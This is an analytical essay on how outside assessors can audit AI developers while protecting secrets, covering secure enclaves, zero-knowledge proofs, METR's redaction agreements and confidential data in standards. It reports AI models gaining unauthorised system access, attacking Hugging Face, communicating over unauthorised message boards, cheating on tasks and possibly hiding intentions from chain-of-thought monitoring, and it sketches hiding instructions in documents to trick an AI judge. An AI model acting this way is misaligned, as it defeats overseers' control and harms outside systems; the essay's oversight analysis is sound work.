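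Attestation shows which program ran, but that program could have been written to cheat. If it contains an instruction to copy the tests to the developer, the enclave will carry it out. Each side therefore needs to read the other's code, which may also contain trade secrets.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that aren't secret. A developer could hide parts of its code if software in the enclave confirmed that those parts used only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.

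### A test of Google's Gemini

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions out of a developer's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked questions in about half of 31 models. A leak can be accidental, for example if a developer records an evaluator's questions and later trains on those records. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that evaluators have long relied on contracts and promises not to keep records.

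In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test that protected both sides. AVERI, an auditing research institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with reserve questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore.

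| | Google | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| What it kept secret | The model's weights and the code that runs it | The questions and the model's answers |
| What it learned | That the agreed program had run | The answers, which its staff then graded |
| Whom it still had to trust | The chipmakers, and the people who wrote and checked the enclave's software | The same people, and Google |

AVERI had to trust Google more than an enclave is designed to require. An enclave is meant to protect its users from a dishonest cloud provider, as long as the provider doesn't conspire with the chipmaker. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, and a Google service signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code also used proprietary operations that AVERI couldn't inspect or check against the agreed list, which AVERI knew and accepted. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the exact system software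 to confirm its fingerprint.

These gaps affect the result as well as the secrecy of the questions, because AVERI couldn't read the code that produced the answers. Hosting the test with a different cloud company would have removed part of the problem, but Google would then have had to send its encrypted weights to a rival's data centre.

Even so, the method has advanced quickly. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute that used only public material, running GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The Gemini test protected real secrets on both sides, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. They say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. Standard contracts and software could therefore help more than faster chips. NIST, the US standards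 agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### Looking inside a model in an enclave

AVERI saw only Gemini's answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested whether an evaluator could also study a model's internal activity without being able to copy the weights. Its trial used GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight linked GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. They work for Tinfoil, which hosted the trial and sells the service it used.

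Pour Demain's design gives evaluators limited white-box access. They can record activity in the model's hidden layers, change it to see how the answers change, and trace which parts of the model handle a question. Other software restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave. The design would suit the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested.

The enclave made this kind of work 33% to 38% slower, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. The difference comes from how the computer's main processor sends instructions to the GPU. Normally, it saves a sequence of instructions once and the GPU replays it for each new word. The tool that records internal activity can't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send hundreds of instructions separately, and the enclave encrypts them.

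Most of the delay, however, came from the recording tool rather than the enclave. In a breakdown that appears to come from a different model, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds. With the tool, it took 1.567 seconds outside an enclave and 2.168 seconds inside one. An evaluator would wait almost five times as long as an ordinary user, which is tolerable for an audit.

The trial shows that the equipment can handle a very large model. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial put no developer's secret at risk. McCann-Sayles and Verma also report how fast the tests ran but not whether the results revealed anything about the model's safety.

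### Attacks on the hardware

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that enclaves make attacks harder but can't protect data from a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It also notes that the technology lacks security certifications.

In an audit, the administrator works for whoever runs the computers. The evaluator's questions are at risk if the developer runs them, but if the evaluator does, the developer could lose its weights, which would be a far greater loss. Developers will therefore probably insist on hosting the enclave themselves or using a cloud company they trust. An evaluator can limit its risk by bringing only some of its questions and replacing them regularly.

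Software mistakes can also defeat an enclave. The security firm Trail of Bits examined the enclaves that WhatsApp uses to summarise private messages. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), it advises developers to include all critical data in the fingerprint and never to trust data outside it. For example, if the fingerprint covers a program but not its settings file, someone could change the program's behaviour without changing the fingerprint.

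*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) points out a trade-off in running the same test on two manufacturers' chips. The result would be harder to fake, because an attacker would have to break both chips, but the secrets would be easier to steal, because breaking either one would be enough.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. Its security depends on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chipmaker.

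The developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then runs the model and produces a proof, a file that an auditor can check. The proof expresses the calculation as a huge system of equations, and the auditor's software tests these at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) applies this to a whole audit. The developer proves that it trained a model honestly on a hidden dataset, and then proves the answer to a question about the data or the weights. For example, an auditor could learn, without seeing the dataset, that it contains none of the copyrighted works on a list. But the method reveals the model's architecture, which many developers keep secret. It also can't detect whether someone planted harmful examples in the data before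 training.

For years these proofs were too slow for large language models. As late as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) called them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, two systems could handle models larger than that. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one of them and describes the other, Anthropic's FlashProve. The table compares both with zkLLM, an older system measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). A token is a word or part of a word.

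| System | Model and parameters | What it proves | Time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | By default, the next token after a 1,024-token passage | About 9 seconds per passage, in batches of 24 | Yes |

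The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. FlashProve uses a model that activates 16 billion of its parameters for each token, which saves a lot of computation. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check the random choices a chatbot normally makes between likely words. Sable does, but its proofs gradually reveal the weights, and would leak those of a closed model after about 20,000 proofs.

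Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, proving a challenge of 512 tokens took 131 seconds, after roughly half an hour to commit to the weights. By comparison, leading models are trained on trillions of tokens.

These proofs also don't hide an evaluator's tests from the developer, who has to read the questions to run the model on them. An enclave is better when both sides have secrets to protect. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties trust only cryptography, and enclaves when they are willing to trust hardware.

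### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An enclave or a proof can show that certain weights produced certain answers, but customers might be using other weights. Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to link the audited model to the one customers use. The enclave that runs the audit publishes the result in a public log, along with the fingerprints of the model and the test. The developer then serves customers from another enclave, which loads only a model with the same fingerprint. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit.

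The prototype ran three benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model, compressed to save memory. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 on an ordinary GPU. Most of this gap arose because the prototype's enclaves had no GPUs, and the newer trials suggest the gap would now be far smaller. The developer would still have to serve every customer from an enclave.

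Spot checks with proofs might take less computing. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to produce it, so proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 5% to the computing. The developer would have to commit to all its answers before the auditor chose which to check. If the developer had used a different model for 1% of them, 300 random checks would catch the substitution about 95% of the time.

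But Sable can prove answers only from a version of the model that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, that version's top-ranked token matched the original's 86% of the time. The developer would have to give customers the whole-number version, or the proof would cover a model that customers don't use. With either method, the fingerprint must also cover the system prompt and safety filters, which the developer could otherwise weaken after the audit.

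### What the results can give away

Even a perfectly secure enclave releases the agreed result, which may itself contain the secret. xAI's example of a valuable secret was the name of a website that supplies legal text. If an auditor asks whether the dataset includes that website, a one-word answer reveals the secret. Several answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined.

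The developer and the auditor therefore have to agree on the questions as carefully as on the code. Hurel and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds small random errors to statistics so that nobody can reliably tell whether a particular record is in the data. It would protect one person's medical file, but it would not hide the fact that a tenth of the dataset came from a single source.

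### An AI model as go-between

Most company records are emails, minutes and reports, which an ordinary program can't judge. Some researchers therefore want to put a language model in the enclave to read them. Stephenson and colleagues, whose inventor-investor model appeared earlier, propose having AI agents in sealed hardware examine the inventor's idea and agree on a price.

In an audit, the developer and the auditor would choose a model with public weights, so that both could inspect it, and sign an exact list of questions. The developer might upload its release records, and the auditor might ask whether anyone approved a release before the required tests had finished. A simple filter would let only "yes" or "no" leave the enclave. A working prototype of this kind of system already exists.

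The developer could try to cheat by hiding instructions to the model in the documents it submits. Because the weights are public, it could practise on its own copy until the trick worked. The model could also make a mistake, so the developer would need a way to appeal, perhaps by submitting further records to the same enclave. An auditor who receives only "yes" or "no" can't notice something unexpected and ask about it. It might be better for a human auditor to visit first, find out which questions matter, and then use the model to recheck the answers every week.

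### Claims that no computer can check

All these methods depend on what the developer submits. An enclave can confirm that a model passed a test, but not that the company has no other, more dangerous model. To rule out such a model, auditors would need the full accounts of computing power and the inspections that Brundage and colleagues reserve for their two highest assurance levels.

Records of decisions have a similar weakness. A company can store its minutes with a digital fingerprint, which proves that nobody has changed them since, but the minutes may have been incomplete from the start. If a manager dismissed a safety warning in a private conversation, there is no file to check in an enclave, and an auditor would have to hear about it from someone who was there.

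## Who decides what an outside assessor may publish

An assessor who has read the records and spoken to the people involved may still not be free to publish what they learned. Confidentiality agreements usually let the developer read a draft before publication and remove its trade secrets. Depending on the wording, the developer could also use that right to soften criticism or block the report.

The fullest record of how developers control what outside assessors may publish comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator that has assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published many of the terms they agreed to.

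### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR received the full text and a version with Anthropic's planned redactions. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the redactions, much as Brundage and colleagues later recommended.

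METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions on four criteria:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether its stated reasons were sound
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether any missing passage affected METR's disagreements with the report.

Anthropic had removed technical details about how it filtered training data, how it trained its models and how the models differed between generations. It had also removed the status of some internal research. METR agreed that competitors could plausibly benefit from this information and that publishing it would do little for safety or transparency.

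Two of the redacted items affected METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computing, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The other was a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR accepted both redactions but recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had removed, and Anthropic did so in the final report. Readers could then see that part of the argument rested on an estimate they couldn't check. METR couldn't directly verify the estimate either, so it could offer little assurance beyond Anthropic's word.

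The private exchange also made the public report more accurate. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on the models' chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

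Under a mutual confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that Anthropic would check for confidential information and would not seek to approve the conclusions. Anthropic made no changes, but an informal understanding would have given METR little protection if Anthropic had disliked the text.

However, private corrections leave readers less informed. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine and three, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the others. The company deserves credit for the fixes, but someone reading only the published version would not know how many problems an outsider had found.

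METR changed its practice in 2026. When it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it published one review of the version it received in February and another of a revised version from March. It recommended reading the first review. Publishing both let the company correct its report without erasing the original criticism. The report had five redactions, four of them labelled "intellectual property protection", and METR (2026) thought the labels were appropriate.

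In May, METR published a harsher review. It found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. The confidentiality agreement evidently did not stop METR from disclosing Anthropic's embarrassing mistake.

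This report contained no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which Anthropic had summarised without publishing the underlying evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Evidence that a company never puts in its report does not need redacting, so its absence does not leave the visible gap that a redaction would.

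### The Frontier Risk Report

METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

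METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May. None of the four companies had the right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, which it described as a notice, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

Under this procedure, a company could withhold a figure that would help its rivals, but it had no right to demand milder conclusions in return for releasing one. It still had some influence over the conclusions, because it could choose which supporting facts to withhold.

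A company could also withdraw, without METR telling the public, until it approved the release of any non-public information. Readers of the public report therefore can't tell whether any company besides the four it names started the process and left. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn to avoid publicity, even if that report contained no trade secrets.

METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is harder to justify to a customer or legislator, who may want to know which company is safest.

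A reader commented under METR's summary, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was true of this voluntary exercise, because a company that left could have kept building models, while METR would have had no internal evidence about it.

### What readers can infer from a redaction summary

METR now puts a redaction summary statement near the start of its reports. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the redactions it noted. The statement is meant to help readers, who can't judge the importance of confidential evidence they haven't seen.

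Readers can infer from a clean statement that METR knew what the company had removed and did not think any unmentioned redaction would change the conclusions. The company may still have removed some details. The four companies cut several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, which METR didn't consider important enough to mention individually.

METR also decided for itself what counted as "important", and another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from one of the missing details. The statement does not cover evidence the company never provided, questions the agreement excluded or claims METR decided not to make.

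The statement is useful only if the assessor has a contractual right to publish it. Otherwise the company could remove a passage and then the sentence disclosing the removal. For its later work with Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This right does a developer very little harm, because readers learn that a secret exists but not what it is.

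### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed on 29 July 2026 to let outsiders investigate how the models had behaved. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR did the work at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation.

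They had planned one two-day visit. They raised questions in their first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and the company invited them back for two days in early August. It invited them again in mid-August to fill gaps they had identified in a second report, bringing the total to six days.

The agreement covered seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did they have?
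3. What were the main events, and in what order?
4. How did the models reason about what they were doing?
5. Did they try to conceal it?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. This was reasonable, since many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete as intended, and METR found that this pushed the models to look for ways to cheat. But the question also directed attention to a cause outside the model. METR had described in an earlier post what such an investigation could cover. The agreement left out three of those topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

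OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said this period ran from the first time a model gained administrator access to a particular internal system to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, models had been communicating through unauthorised message boards during training since May, and the breach of its own systems continued after 13 July. METR could not investigate the earlier communication or the continued breach. The quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident were also out of scope.

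These limits are open to the objection that they excluded the questions on which OpenAI had most to lose. METR could explain in detail what the models did over a few days in July, but not whether the company should have foreseen it or had fixed the problem. In OpenAI's defence, its own inquiry was still under way, and three people could not have investigated everything in six days. Even a narrow inquiry is useful if readers know its limits, and OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms.

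#### Evidence chosen by the company

METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for data. On its first two visits, it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for models that had used the main message board.

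The researchers then checked whether the larger collection was complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and trying to find the transcript of the model that had written each one. From this they estimated that the models in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many individual transcripts had small gaps. Other assessors could use the same check whenever a company chooses the evidence.

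METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It used them to have GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the model it was reading about, and may have made the behaviour appear more innocent than it was. Using another company's model would have avoided that conflict, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system read its most sensitive records.

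#### From over 100 excerpts to thirty

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report except the agreed description of scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the models' raw chains of thought. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations. METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as such.

OpenAI had some reason to protect this material, since chains of thought are useful for distillation. Sato told readers on METR's behalf that it had also removed some longer reasoning extracts from its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. But a hundred short excerpts would be very little training data. They might still reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models to reason, but limiting the number of excerpts is a crude way to prevent that, because thirty revealing excerpts could do more damage than a hundred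 uninformative ones.

Paraphrasing keeps the general meaning but loses some of the evidence. When a model writes that it knows an action is outside its task, its exact words help readers judge whether it understood this or was repeating a phrase. With a paraphrase, they have to rely on METR's interpretation.

OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the main model. That context might have helped outsiders judge whether other models were likely to behave the same way. The agreed questions already excluded how training produced the behaviour, so the questions and the redaction together left the public with little information about the model's training.

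OpenAI commented on more than trade secrets. In response, METR corrected the draft and changed its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone." Some of these changes may have made the report fairer and easier to read. But in October 2025 METR could say that it hadn't changed its conclusions or tone because of Anthropic's review, and it couldn't say the same about OpenAI's.

#### What METR admitted, and why it defended the exercise

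METR acknowledged that concern about future investigations affected some of its decisions when writing, editing, and negotiating redactions. It did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

This admission makes the report more credible in one way, because METR didn't have to make it, but readers can't tell which sentences it applies to. The admission also shows that an assessor that refuses payment isn't fully independent if it still needs the company's permission for its next investigation.

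METR nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought outsiders into an ongoing investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them, and made nine researchers available for detailed conversations at a busy time. It also supplied more data when METR found gaps. An assessor who demanded every record might have received none of this, because OpenAI was free to refuse.

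I think METR was right about access, but the terms on scope and editing would make a poor model for other investigations.

### A broader agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate these incidents under a much broader agreement.

| | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic investigation |
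|---|---|---|
| Time | Two days planned, six in the end | Eight weeks, with extensions by mutual agreement |
| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July 2026, set by OpenAI | Includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Nine researchers spoke to METR in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |

Access to transcripts from other periods lets METR look for a wider pattern, which it couldn't do at OpenAI. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but the agreement requires both sides to consent to an extension.

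Anthropic originally reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR's outside review, its staff found transcripts that the search had missed, and these led them to the fourth incident. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, and concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. An outsider who had seen only the July account would have started with too favourable a picture.

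The permission for employees to speak may matter most. Employees normally have their own confidentiality agreements, and one who is unsure whether an evaluator may see a document has good reason to say nothing. A general permission removes much of that uncertainty.

These terms deal with what METR may learn, not what it may publish. By mid-October Anthropic had gone further and given METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). METR's next reports showed how widely access and publication could differ.

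### When the public sees the verdict without the evidence

On 20 October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they started the review before the new access terms and relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

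METR's review was still critical, calling Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm. METR also saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

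This is a good use of confidential access. The examples could stay secret, perhaps for sound security reasons, while the public learned that the omitted examples made the company's monitoring look worse. A redaction that gives readers too favourable an impression does much less harm if someone can tell them so.

Anthropic's restraint doesn't show that a veto is harmless. If a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that it existed, so the published reviews are the ones that companies allowed. An assessor who knows about the veto may also write more cautiously from the start.

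Two weeks later Anthropic made much heavier use of its right to redact. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

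Anthropic's reason is plausible. A rival would want evidence about what makes AI research faster, and such evidence fits the definition of a trade secret well. But the redactions made this finding particularly hard to check. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how it analysed the test results, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose far more from redactions when experts could reasonably disagree about what the evidence means than when an auditor is only confirming that a company ran a required test.

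METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

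METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was defensible, but it gave an impression of safety that the private estimate barely supported. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

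Anthropic let METR publish this criticism but withheld most of the technical evidence about acceleration. That suggests Anthropic was mainly protecting its research, although nobody outside the two organisations can check each redaction.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors depend on employees as well as documents, and a dispute at OpenAI showed the risk to those employees. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

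OpenAI described a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

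Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator may still send it something that company policy doesn't allow. A company can also enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. Deciding between these explanations would require the policy, the messages and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar breaches.

Whatever happened, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an outside assessor. Even those who don't believe that OpenAI punished criticism may hold back if they are unsure where the limits are and could lose their job over a mistake. An agreement like Anthropic's, which expressly allows staff to share confidential information with METR, would reduce that fear. It would also help if the agreement barred the company from punishing anyone for a good-faith disclosure to the assessor, and required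 staff to report accidental disclosures so that the assessor could protect or delete the material.

### Which terms protect secrets

A developer needs to protect its trade secrets just as much after a favourable finding as after a critical one. This gives a rough test for the terms in METR's agreements. If a company would have little use for a term after a favourable finding, the term probably protects its reputation rather than its trade secrets.

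| Term | What it mainly protects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Removing technical details that rivals could use | Secrets | The details are valuable whatever the assessor concludes |
| Limiting the number of reasoning excerpts | Secrets, but imprecisely | The limit ignores what each excerpt reveals |
| Choosing the dates and questions | Either | It can exclude unrelated research or an earlier failure |
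| Commenting on emphasis and tone | Reputation | Tone reveals nothing a rival could use |
| Withdrawing silently | Reputation | It hides the fact that an assessment began |
| Vetoing the whole report | Mostly reputation | The company could protect its secrets by redacting them |

Companies also have a legitimate interest in their reputation, so they should have a chance to correct an assessor's mistakes before publication. A company could send factual corrections in writing and publish a reply if the assessor rejects them. To show what changed, the assessor could keep the original draft for an oversight body or publish two versions, as METR did in March.

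Assessors can also protect secrets without letting a company edit their conclusions. METR (2026) sorts confidential material into six levels and keeps the most sensitive material within restricted groups of staff. This reduces the risk of a leak during the work, and the company can then check the final text for any remaining confidential material.

The most important change would be to narrow what a company can redact. In both the Hugging Face investigation and the study of Anthropic's research, the company could remove any "non-public information". That covers much more than trade secrets. For example, it includes a warning that a manager ignored, which has no value to a competitor. State disclosure laws at least require a permitted reason for each redaction. A contract could do the same, allowing redactions only for trade secrets, security risks, personal data and information that belongs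 to someone else. It could also have an independent person read any disputed passage and make the final decision on whether to redact it.

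## How confidential information can shape a public standard

A standard applies to companies that had no part in the audits used to write it. If it requires 20 days of testing before a release, a developer that thinks five are enough will want to know why, and the reason may be in the confidential test records of its larger rivals.

### How a committee writes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. Its members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts, many of them from technology companies. A typical standard goes through five stages:

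1. A member proposes the standard, and the others vote on whether to start work.
2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies comment on the draft, usually after consulting experts at home, and the group revises it.
4. The national bodies vote on the revised draft, and the public can comment on it. ISO calls this the enquiry stage.
5. After any final changes, and another vote if necessary, ISO and IEC publish the standard.

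The committee looks for consensus, meaning that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) notes that the whole process usually takes about three years.

This procedure is poorly suited to confidential information. If a developer gave evidence for requiring 20 days, its rivals in the working group would hear it. If that evidence went into a draft, dozens of national bodies would pass it to their own experts, some of whom work for other rivals.

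The final text can't be secret either. ISO and IEC allow only requirements that someone can verify, and nobody can verify compliance with a method they aren't allowed to know. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that European standards supporting EU legislation form part of EU law, and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them. That ruling matters for the AI Act because a joint committee of two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, writes the Act's technical standards.

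| | ISO/IEC | CEN-CENELEC | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the draft | Experts nominated by national bodies | Experts nominated by European national bodies | NIST staff |
| Who sees early drafts | National bodies, their experts and partner organisations | The same, including groups that represent consumers, workers and small businesses | Often anyone |
| When the public can comment | At the enquiry stage | At the enquiry stage | Whenever NIST publishes a draft |
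| Who decides | National bodies | National bodies, with votes weighted partly by population | NIST |

The rules at ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC mainly control who receives drafts. NTIA found at least one AI standard that, during its development, only ISO/IEC members and people with access through a national member could read. Such a rule excludes the public but admits competitors, from whom a developer needs to protect its trade secrets. NIST is more open, but it usually publishes the comments it receives and asks people to leave out confidential business information.

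A committee could make its experts sign confidentiality agreements, but those experts could not then explain the evidence to the national bodies that have to vote on the draft.

### Pooling the findings of several audits

Developers could instead contribute their findings to a pool, whose manager would remove the names and give the committee only combined results. METR's joint report on four developers came close to this.

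Pooling protects secrets poorly when few developers contribute. Suppose three developers report how often a longer round of testing found a dangerous ability that the first round had missed, and the pool publishes only the average, 20%. A developer whose own figure is 10% can work out that the other two average 25%. With two contributors, each could work out the other's exact figure. A description of an unusual failure may also identify the company if only one developer has a model that could fail that way.

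Removing such details makes the evidence less useful. An engineer who reads only that "one developer's test missed a cyber ability" can't tell whether their own test has the same fault.

Outsiders can check the pool's calculations but not the findings submitted to it. A company that submits its own findings can leave out embarrassing ones. Auditors could submit findings directly, but only if their contracts allowed it, so a developer that supports better standards could write that permission into its audit contracts from the start.

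Competition law limits what the pool can contain. Companies that know each other's release dates or spending plans can compete less vigorously without agreeing to. American authorities once treated some exchanges of price and cost data as safe if an outside party collected the figures, they were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each statistic, and no company supplied more than a quarter of the data behind it. They wrote this guidance for health care, but lawyers applied it widely in other industries. The authorities withdrew it in 2023, so meeting the conditions no longer guarantees that they will treat an exchange as safe. A pool of leading AI developers might struggle to meet the conditions anyway, because one company could easily account for more than a quarter of the tests.

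Records of failed safety tests are probably less sensitive than prices, especially if the pool excludes release dates and research budgets. The contributors' legal position would be weaker if they used the results to agree privately to delay their model releases. European Commission guidelines from 2023 are more favourable to standards that any competitor can help write through a transparent procedure and that nobody has to adopt.

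### A neutral body that reads the records

Airlines can learn from each other's safety data without opening their records to rivals. Since 2007 they have contributed flight data to a programme that MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. The programme's analysts look for dangers that affect several airlines and share the combined results.

A similar body for AI could read every developer's records of tests that missed a model's abilities. It might then tell a standards committee that testers found most of those abilities within 15 more days of work. The committee could use this finding to set a minimum testing time without learning how anyone had found the abilities. The finding would reveal much less than a pool of case descriptions. The body could also ask a developer about a puzzling record, which a committee reading anonymous summaries can't do.

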